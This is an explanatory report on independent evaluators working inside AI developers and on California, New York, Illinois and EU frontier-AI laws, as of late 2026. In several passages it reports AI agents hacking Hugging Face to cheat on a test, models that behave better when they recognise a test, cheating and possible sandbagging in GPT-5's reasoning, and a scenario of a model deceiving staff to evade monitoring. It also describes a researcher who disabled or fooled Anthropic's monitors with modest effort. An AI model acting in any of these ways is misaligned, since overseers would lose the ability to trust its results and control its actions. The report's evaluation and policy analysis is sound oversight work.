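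New law, rather than either of these explanations, accounts for the fuller frameworks of 2026. The Future of Life Institute links the updates to approaching deadlines in the United States and Europe, and Anthropic's compliance document cites the California and EU rules. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and to summarise their risk assessments by the time they release a new frontier model. If it had applied in July 2025, xAI would have broken it by waiting six weeks to report on Grok 4. The effect of the European rules is less clear so far, since Mistral signed the EU's code of practice but still had no framework in June 2026.

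The same law may have made companies more cautious about what they promise. It requires a developer to comply with the framework it publishes, so a strict commitment in that framework, such as an unconditional promise to pause, could become a legal duty that the state can enforce. Anthropic dropped its promise less than two months after the law took effect, but there is no evidence that the law was the reason. OpenAI had added its own exception before California passed the law.

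## Independent evaluators outside government

Even where a law requires a developer to follow its own safety framework, the developer usually runs the tests and judges the results. Independent evaluators can check that judgement without a government's help. In autumn 2026 some began working inside Anthropic, and OpenAI agreed to admit others. They have shown that they can do demanding technical work inside a company, but they need the company's invitation, and the company largely decides what evidence the public may read.

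METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. Apollo Research, which began work in 2023, looks for models that appear to share their developers' goals while pursuing others (Apollo Research, 2024). Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies how AI models behave. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names these three and Goodfire as its first "embedded" assessors, outsiders who work inside the company. Anthropic works with METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

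### From contract to publication

An independent evaluation starts with a contract, because no federal law requires developers to give outside evaluators access. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) helped METR structure and negotiate a pilot with four developers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest public account of the terms of such a contract.

Transluce's staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December 2026. They will examine the company's own alignment evaluations, which test whether a model deceives people, manipulates them or hacks its rewards. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Any company would want to screen outsiders before giving them access to its models, but it could also use the screening to keep out a known critic.

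OpenAI has the most opportunity to withhold information when it grants access. Transluce gets a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally, and can read their raw chains of thought. It also gets evaluations that OpenAI selects, many transcripts from earlier training and tests, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its systems are safe. If OpenAI had 20 relevant evaluations and showed Transluce the best eight, Transluce could judge only those eight. Transluce can ask for more and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so a refusal may at least embarrass the company.

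The testers can run some of their own tests on the models available to them. OpenAI receives their report before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce keeps editorial control and can tell readers if the restrictions significantly affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings. The committee is independent of OpenAI's managers but is part of OpenAI's governance.

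Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about internal-only models. If it found that such a model deceived its users far more often than any released one, the committee would learn this but the public would not, at least until OpenAI released the model or changed the terms.

### Why evaluators want to work inside

Outside evaluators used to get a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons this is inadequate. A model may do serious harm inside the company long before release, for example by tampering with its successor. Many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a tester cannot see by questioning the model. And a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. Apollo adds that testing the final version could not have caught the July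 incident in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

The argument is strong, although it comes from an organisation that was preparing to become an embedded evaluator. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted it in an essay of 12 September 2026, which mentioned METR and recommended embedding evaluators in the leading companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same day that OpenAI would do likewise.

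The two companies then gave evaluators different levels of access. In October, Anthropic gave METR staff what it called "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. OpenAI's pilot appears much more restrictive than Altman's promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

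Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them. He thought the pilot plausibly met OpenAI's pledge under the White House Accord but fell short of the one Altman made. OpenAI and Transluce intend to arrange broader access in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

| | METR at Anthropic, August–October 2026 | Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced November 2026 |
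|---|---|---|---|
| Size and length | About 2.5 full-time posts for 11 weeks | Six weeks | Six people for four months |
| Subject | Whether AI is speeding up AI research | Quality of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or control |
| Access | Internal data and interviews | A handful of models, selected evaluations, transcripts and safety documents | Limited access covering training, evaluation and internal use |
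| Publication | Anthropic may redact anything non-public; METR may disclose that it did so | OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models | Public reports; Apollo may explain the limits on its work |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats an evaluator's right to explain the limits on what it could examine as essential. METR and Transluce secured similar rights. These rights help readers distinguish an evaluator that found no problem from one that was unable to look, but they do not supply the missing evidence.

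### Whether AI research at Anthropic had sped up

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most ambitious of these projects to have finished. METR examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI itself. This matters because AI that helps build better AI could make progress compound, leaving people less time to check each new model.

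Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, from 12 August to 29 October, METR staff held about 15 interviews and studied Anthropic's data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's longer list of this material, which includes measurements from different stages of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI sped up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

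*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did not try the unreleased models itself and had not asked to. METR therefore based its conclusions on Anthropic's measurements. It could question the staff who made them, but it did not rerun the benchmarks.

For its main calculation, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. The result varied considerably with the method.

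| Estimate | Rate of improvement compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

The confidence interval makes the estimate look more certain than it is. Brinsa explains that the interval covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of models. A different assumption about how task difficulty varies could move the estimate almost anywhere between 1.1 and 2.9, and METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

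The lower figure of 1.4 could arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR judged overall that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though its team was not unanimous. It could not rule out either 1.3 times or three times the earlier rate. At 1.3 times, a year would bring as much progress as about 16 months did before, and at three times, as much as three years did. Policymakers would reasonably respond to these cases very differently.

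METR was more confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic's rate of model improvement has doubled, it would have risen to only about 1.2 times the earlier rate without AI's contribution. Other causes are also plausible, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

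In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees gave much larger figures for their own productivity, estimating on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR rightly treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher may set up an experiment in an hour instead of a day and then still wait just as long for the training run, or find that the idea was useless.

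The estimate also covers only tasks whose results a computer or a language model can grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's caution that progress on messier work might be slower. Such work includes deciding which experiment is worth running, which matters a great deal in AI research.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but it could not describe key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (getting better results from the same computing power), or details of the bottlenecks that might slow research.

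Anthropic said that the redactions protected information that could help other AI developers accelerate. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

The explanation is credible. A table showing which methods had doubled the pace of research would be valuable to competitors, and publishing it could worsen the risk METR was studying. But some of the same evidence would help readers judge whether 1.3 or 3 was closer to the truth. METR conceded that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

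The problem would ease if someone other than METR could read the redacted evidence in confidence. Mowshowitz, taking up a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper, wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic's information. Legislators' staff could then compare the redacted evidence with the published conclusion without sharing that evidence with OpenAI or Google. Independent evaluators could not do this themselves because they have no subpoena power.

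Anthropic also dropped one of METR's planned checks partway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR would have examined how the company divided its computing power between improving models' capabilities and making them safer. That division would have been one of the few hard measures of whether a company takes safety as seriously as it claims. The cancellation is publicly known only because METR was free to disclose it.

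### The gap between two versions of the August report

METR's second publication that day was about Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. METR had read both the public and private versions, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

Publicly, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2", as Brinsa quotes it. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) relayed the same message to investors. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

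The public sentence was probably accurate by Anthropic's own estimate, but it was misleading because a reader told "not yet by a factor of 2" might assume a factor of 1.3 or 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold based on a factor of two. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity and had not seen the redacted evidence. She concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

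METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This criticism is an example of what deep access can add, because an outsider could not have made it from the public report alone.

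### A pre-release test and a one-month pilot

Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR tested whether it or models in the near future might pose a catastrophic risk of escaping human control. This was the older kind of evaluation, a test of one model before its release. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes two checks on the results.

METR used an AI system to review GPT-5's written reasoning. Deliberate underperformance would have made the model's test scores meaningless, but the review suggested that this was unlikely. It also detected many cases of cheating. OpenAI then answered an "assurance checklist" of questions about factors that could have made the results misleading. The answers increased METR's confidence, but METR had to trust that they were accurate.

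An evaluator could do all this without learning how OpenAI used the model internally or how quickly it was developing the successor. The assessment of Anthropic covered the company's rate of progress but included no hands-on tests. Neither kind of evaluation can replace the other, and METR has continued to do both. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions a pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's later models.

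Between these two exercises, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. The four companies let METR test internal models, read their chains of thought and review non-public evidence about how the companies controlled their AI agents. METR examined whether an agent had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", in which it would run inside the company without anyone's permission or knowledge.

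METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed in its public report, but they had no editorial control. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted it. Less than six months after that report, Anthropic withheld most of the key evidence about its research, so readers could check less of what METR found even though METR had gained deeper access to the company.

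The subject matter may be one reason. A company can fix an embarrassing weakness in its monitoring and then let METR describe it, but a method for speeding up research keeps its commercial value until competitors discover it themselves. If that is right, evaluators will find it hardest to publish evidence about the trend that worried Britain's AI Security Institute in November.

### Who pays the evaluators

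Donations pay for most of METR's work. Its donors include The Audacious Project (a funding initiative at TED), foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences, and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. METR accepts no money from AI companies and refuses donations that frontier developers' employees make or direct. But it does use many free tokens, the units in which developers charge for using their models.

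Governments also fund some independent evaluation. The UK institute is among METR's donors, and a small part of METR's income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. If governments generally withdrew from safety evaluation, METR would lose some income but could probably survive.

Under a similar policy, Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. An evaluator could hardly do the work without this help, since the models run on OpenAI's machines.

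Apollo Research works more closely with the companies. Before the pilot, it had worked with OpenAI to test the company's training against scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. This gives Apollo valuable experience, but it may now have to assess methods it helped to study. Apollo also promotes a monitoring product, Watcher, on its website, so it may have commercial interests that METR lacks. It relies on disclosing the conditions and limits of its work so that readers can judge for themselves.

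Anthropic and OpenAI have adopted their own rules on evaluators' conflicts of interest. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. OpenAI's protocols cover conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", which presumably restrict staff moves between an evaluator and the company.

Developers' fees could pay for far more evaluators than donations do, but they would make evaluators financially dependent on the companies they evaluate. Companies also pay their financial auditors, who work under professional standards and can face legal liability for bad work. AI evaluators do not yet have many such standards or face much liability. Donations avoid dependence on developers, but the amount available depends on what interests donors and does not automatically grow when developers release more models.

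### Whether dependence on developers biases results

METR's policy mostly addresses the usual worry that an evaluator will please whoever pays it, but an evaluator that takes no money still needs companies to invite it back. Bot Mutiny reports that METR has acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Evaluators' job prospects can also create conflicts of interest. One member of the team that assessed Anthropic had received and declined a job offer from the company. METR sensibly disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. But few people have the skills for this kind of evaluation, and the companies they evaluate are among their most likely future employers.

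METR also has a less noticed interest in the policies it reviews. It prototyped the idea of tying a developer's safeguards to measurements of its models' capabilities, and many developers later adopted policies based on that idea. When METR reviews a company's compliance with such a policy, it is partly judging whether its own approach works.

The best evidence against these concerns is METR's published criticism of Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the research-automation section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. A staff survey that Anthropic had relied on provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, framing and grouping of answers. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR deeper access than before, which suggests that the company does not exclude evaluators for criticizing it.

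METR has also found practical faults in AI companies' monitoring. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI agent, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. METR cautioned that current models would find this very hard, because monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes. In a three-week exercise at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in that company's monitoring too. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

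The criticism of the August report is stronger evidence of independence than the headline finding of November. No company gains from the news that its public risk report understated something its private one disclosed. In November, however, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its models are improving twice as fast as before.

METR could also be biased in the other direction and interpret uncertain results as more alarming than they are. It exists to warn the world about losing control of AI, and some of its donors presumably give because they share that concern. METR reports wide ranges and lists reasons why the true acceleration might be lower, which makes this bias seem less likely, but readers cannot rule it out without seeing the redacted evidence.

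Published criticism also comes only from evaluators that companies have given access. If a developer quietly avoided the harshest evaluators, outsiders would not know. The evidence shows that METR can criticise Anthropic and keep its access, which is encouraging, but one evaluator's experience with one company does not show that critics in general can do the same.

Bias would do the most damage where evaluators rely on judgement, and at present they have to rely on it a lot. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. AI evaluators often have to decide what the evidence means without the kind of detailed standard that accountants use to check a company's books. In that situation, publishing the evidence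 protects against bias better than any rule about fees, so redaction is a bigger problem than free tokens.

### Whether the sector grew after January 2025

Independent evaluators are doing more work, and more intrusive work, than they did before President Trump revoked the reporting rule. METR's record over 17 months is an example.

| Period | METR's work | New kind of access |
|---|---|---|
| June–August 2025 | Evaluation of GPT-5 before release | Model's reasoning; developer's answers to a checklist |
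| February–March 2026 | Pilot with four developers | Internal models and non-public evidence from several companies |
| First half of 2026 | Test of monitoring at Anthropic | A researcher working inside with access to internal systems |
| August–October 2026 | Assessment of research at Anthropic | Internal research data and forecasts |
| From October 2026 | Continuing work at Anthropic | Six staff with "employee-like" access |

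Funding and staffing are harder to track because there is no consistent data over time for the sector. In November 2026, METR's website listed at least 25 technical staff and seven operations staff.

METR appears to have too few people to cover five or six developers in the same depth as Anthropic. Six people at Anthropic are equal to about a quarter of the technical staff METR lists, and METR has also agreed to work at OpenAI. A single staff count cannot show whether METR has grown.

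The sector probably grew because companies needed someone other than themselves to vouch for their safety, not because the government withdrew. The most important step, embedding evaluators, followed a summer of incidents in which AI agents acted against real targets, and the White House encouraged outside evaluation through its September accord. Laws that require audits may create steadier demand.

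### What outside groups cannot supply

Independent evaluators lack the government's classified knowledge, which CAISI can draw on through specialists at the NSA and the national laboratories. SecureBio can offer expertise in biology, but a developer cannot give SecureBio's staff security clearances.

Protecting secrets is also difficult for a small organisation. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from that year. In March attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a substantial bill. In May others probed its systems and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. Frontier developers have reason to worry about an evaluator that holds several companies' secrets, and some will use that worry as an excuse to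 share less.

No independent evaluator can force a company to give it access. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, all of which chose to cooperate. xAI and the leading Chinese developers, which got some of the worst grades for risk assessment in 2026, are not on its list of partners. Evaluators can test open-weight models without permission, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's, but they cannot see how a company uses AI internally unless it cooperates. Even when Anthropic cooperated, it did not complete the check on its computing power, and evaluators could not require it to.

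An evaluator also has no authority to delay a release or slow a company's research. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed an early-warning threshold, but Anthropic alone decides when it has met the thresholds in its policy. On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. METR's work may have hastened the announcement, though Anthropic had already warned investors that it might soon meet the threshold.

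## Laws that create or would create evaluation duties

Independent evaluators can work inside a developer only if it invites them, but statutes could change that. Since the federal reporting duty lapsed in January 2025, three American states have passed laws on frontier models, and the European Union has gained powers to enforce its own. The state laws replace much of the reporting that the federal duty required and make more of it public, but none gives anyone the right to test a model. The EU has given its officials that right but has few staff to use it.

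### What the four laws require

Governor Gavin Newsom called California's SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York and Illinois mostly followed it. All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, which was the general threshold in the revoked federal order. Their heaviest duties fall on "large" developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. All three define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

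The state entries come from the laws as published in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), by the New York State Senate (2026) and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The European column covers the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
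|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only for large developers | Same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same thresholds as California | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
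| What they must publish | Safety framework; report on each new model with summaries of risk assessments | Same, with the framework "in detail" | Same, plus a redacted audit report | Summary of training content; no general duty to publish safety results |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; same 24-hour rule | 72 hours; same 24-hour rule | "Without undue delay" |
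| Outside evaluation | Not required; developer must disclose how far outsiders took part | Same as California | Annual audit of compliance | Not automatic; officials can demand access and test the model |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces | Attorney General | Attorney General; a new state office handles registration | Attorney General; the emergency management agency handles registration | The European Commission, through its AI Office |

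Like the revoked order, the state laws cover the protection of model weights and test results, but they don't require reports of planned training runs or large computing clusters, so a state may not learn about a model until it comes out. The EU comes closer to the old federal reporting duty because, as the European Commission explains, a provider has to report a model with systemic risk while still developing it.

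The state laws require large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The US Commerce Department proposed a similar quarterly report in 2024 but never adopted it. In California, the summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services, and the law exempts them from public records requests.

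The civil penalties in the state laws apply only to large developers. A start-up that had raised billions but sold very little could train a model above the threshold. It would have to issue a basic report at release and promptly report serious incidents, but it would not face these penalties if it failed to do so.

Legislators in California and New York considered stronger bills. An analysis by the California State Assembly calls SB 53 "much narrower" than SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. An early version of New York's bill, published by the New York State Senate, would have made developers keep records detailed enough for third parties to repeat their tests. The final law omits this duty, although it would have been a small burden on developers and made later checks much easier.

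### A release in early 2027

Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $5 billion trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and releases it in all three states and the EU on 1 March 2027.

The European duties begin first. The developer must notify the Commission during development, evaluate the model (including with adversarial tests), and assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also have technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. According to the European Commission, most of the relevant providers have signed a code of practice that explains how to meet the safety duties. The code also calls for independent external evaluations but makes exceptions, for example when a provider cannot find a qualified evaluator.

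Under California's SB 53, the developer must already have a framework on its website. By 1 March it must add a report on the new model, summarizing its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and outsiders' role in them. The law prescribes no particular test, but the developer must comply with its own framework. If it promises there to test whether the model could help someone with biological weapons, skipping that test breaks the law.

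New York requires the same documents, plus a current disclosure statement that names the developer's owners and contacts. The developer must also have paid its share of the new office's costs. Illinois has a similar registration rule from 1 January 2027 and requires the summaries in a machine-readable format. The state's framework and audit duties will not apply for another ten months. A single system card could satisfy all three states' rules on the release report.

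Now suppose that on 10 March the developer learns that its model has deceived staff to get around monitoring, in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. The developer must report this to New York and Illinois within 72 hours, by 13 March, and to California within 15 days, by 25 March. The EU's AI Act sets no fixed number of days, but the EU's code of practice gives deadlines of 2 to 15 days depending on the harm.

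However, many alarming incidents would not meet the states' definition. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so to cheat on a test. The state laws count a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and deception only if it is aimed at the developer's own controls and materially increases catastrophic risk. A lawyer could argue that the attack met neither condition, so OpenAI did not have to report it to California.

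The penalties differ even more. If this developer ignored its framework, California could fine it up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.02% of its annual revenue. The EU could fine it up to $150 million for breaking EU rules. The publicity and lawsuit that come with a state penalty might still hurt, but the fine alone would not deter a company of this size.

### A published framework and a competent tester

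California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require a developer to explain how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. A developer could say that it rarely uses them, then report that no outsider had assessed its new model. This would look bad but comply with the disclosure rule. Neither state can order an evaluation, and neither can stop a release because the tests were poor.

The laws make company documents more reliable. A large developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. When it redacts a document, it must describe and justify the redaction and keep the original for five years. But the laws exempt reasonable statements made in good faith, which could cover many statements. For example, a prosecutor would struggle to show that a sentence like the misleading but probably accurate one in Anthropic's August risk report broke the law.

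Illinois goes further by requiring an independent audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that the other two states have no similar requirement. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting experts in frontier-model safety, and gets access to unredacted documents. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other.

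The audit examines whether the developer followed its own framework, rather than examining the model. If a framework promised three tests for biological risk, the auditor would check that the developer had run them, used the results and put someone senior in charge. The law would not require the auditor to repeat a test or judge whether a competent biologist would have chosen those three. A developer with a modest framework could therefore pass more easily than one that missed a single commitment in an ambitious framework.

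The audit would still reveal things that outsiders currently miss, such as a test that a company announced but never finished. The audit report must describe material deviations, and the developer must publish it within 30 days with "appropriate redactions". State officials can also request the report, but the law entitles them only to a redacted version. This limit is strange because the officials who might need to sue the developer would know less than the auditor it had hired.

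The AI Act is the only one of the four that lets a public body test a model over the developer's objection. The AI Office can request access for an evaluation, require a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission prefers to begin by discussing a provider's practices with it, in what it calls technical compliance dialogues. Britain's AI Security Institute also relies on discussion, but the AI Office, unlike the institute, can use legal powers if discussion fails.

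### Which laws supply the evaluators

Under California's SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services receives reports and the Attorney General can sue, but the law provides no evaluator and doesn't require either office to employ anyone who can test a model. The law also plans a public computing cluster, CalCompute, which might one day help researchers, but that part takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

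New York has more dependable funding, because large developers each pay a proportional share of the new office's costs. The office sits within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. It can make rules and consider additional reporting requirements, so it might develop expertise, but the law doesn't require it to evaluate models.

Illinois also charges developers for administering its law, but it leaves the audits to private firms and assumes that enough of them will exist by 2028. METR accepts no money from AI companies, so unless it changes that policy or works unpaid, other organisations will have to do these audits. Accounting and consulting firms know how to check compliance but lack technical staff. They could hire them, but they would be competing with the developers, who usually pay better.

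Stan reports that the EU unit holding the new powers had only 36 people in July 2026. The UK institute, which has no powers over developers, has far more technical staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy organisation Pour Demain, which judged the planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

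Outside experts will help. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and names Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead adviser. His subjects include model testing. Advisers can tell officials which evidence to ask for, but someone still has to run long tests on several companies' models, and 36 people cannot do much of that while also handling documents, complaints and legal cases.

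### Enforcement so far

In 2026, the EU delayed other parts of the AI Act through a set of amendments called the AI Omnibus. The amendments moved many rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as certain uses in hiring, to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. They kept 2 August 2026 as the start date for enforcing the general-purpose model rules, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that they expanded the AI Office's enforcement role.

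The AI Office began by requesting information from providers. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first formal requests to 24 August and reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional requests about their safety duties. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports requests to more than 30 companies on 1 September. There may have been two rounds of requests, or one of the dates may be wrong.

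On 11 September, after the summer's incidents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told companies to get their models under control and mentioned the power to recall them, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). The AI Office then questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had broken into other organisations' systems, after finding the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

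In November the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. It also asked about claims that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). By 6 December it was assessing the replies, and formal investigations could open that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission is not yet known to have fined a developer under these rules or compelled access to a model.

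It may lack the authority for these cases. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes during testing, and Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, found that legal experts doubted how far the powers extend. The Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the European market. A developer could argue that a version it was still testing in California had not reached that market, even if that version then attacked a European company. If that argument succeeded, the Act, which is the strongest of the four laws, would provide its weakest coverage of the kind of internal use that most worries evaluators.

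Another weakness, according to the open letter that Uuk describes, is that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The signers (several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers) want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to move from questions to evaluations and fines where necessary.

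Enforcement in California is harder to follow because incident reports are confidential and the state's first anonymised summary is not due until January 2027. The New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect by early December 2026, so neither state had anything to enforce.

### Bills on CAISI's legal basis

Congress could make testing by the American centre a permanent public function, which the state laws do not do. In late June 2026, the House Science Committee considered the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write into law the existing role of the centre, then still called CAISI. The bill would also raise the centre's funding to as much as $20 million, from about $15 million in 2026.

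Some legislators wanted to authorise far more money, but Transformer reports that a House rule stopped their amendments because a bill could not exceed the Appropriations Committee's $20 million ceiling. Even that sum would not be guaranteed, since Congress decides separately each year how much to spend.

The bill also orders a study of whether the centre should move from NIST to another part of the Commerce Department or become a separate agency within the department. Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with finding fault in a profitable American product. Some legislators have considered the departments of Energy, War or State instead. Energy has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies and national security experience, but a move could disrupt the centre's small team and its relations with developers for months.

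A legal basis would make it harder for a president to close the centre or change its purpose, and might help it recruit. It would not require anyone to act on the centre's findings. According to Transformer, the centre seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the Commerce Department's export controls took the model offline, and the centre's results had little effect on the decision. Under the bill, developers could still refuse to supply a model.

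The draft Great American AI Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would authorise $100 million for the centre, slightly more than the UK institute's regular annual budget. It would also move the centre out of NIST and have it license and oversee private organisations that audit models. Frontier developers would need a licensed auditor, though they would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. Through licensing, the centre would judge whether auditors are competent, which Illinois leaves mostly to the developer.

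As of July, nobody had introduced the draft as a bill, and its limits on state laws left it almost no chance of passing in that Congress. Its sponsors were trying to pass parts of it separately. In September, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills.

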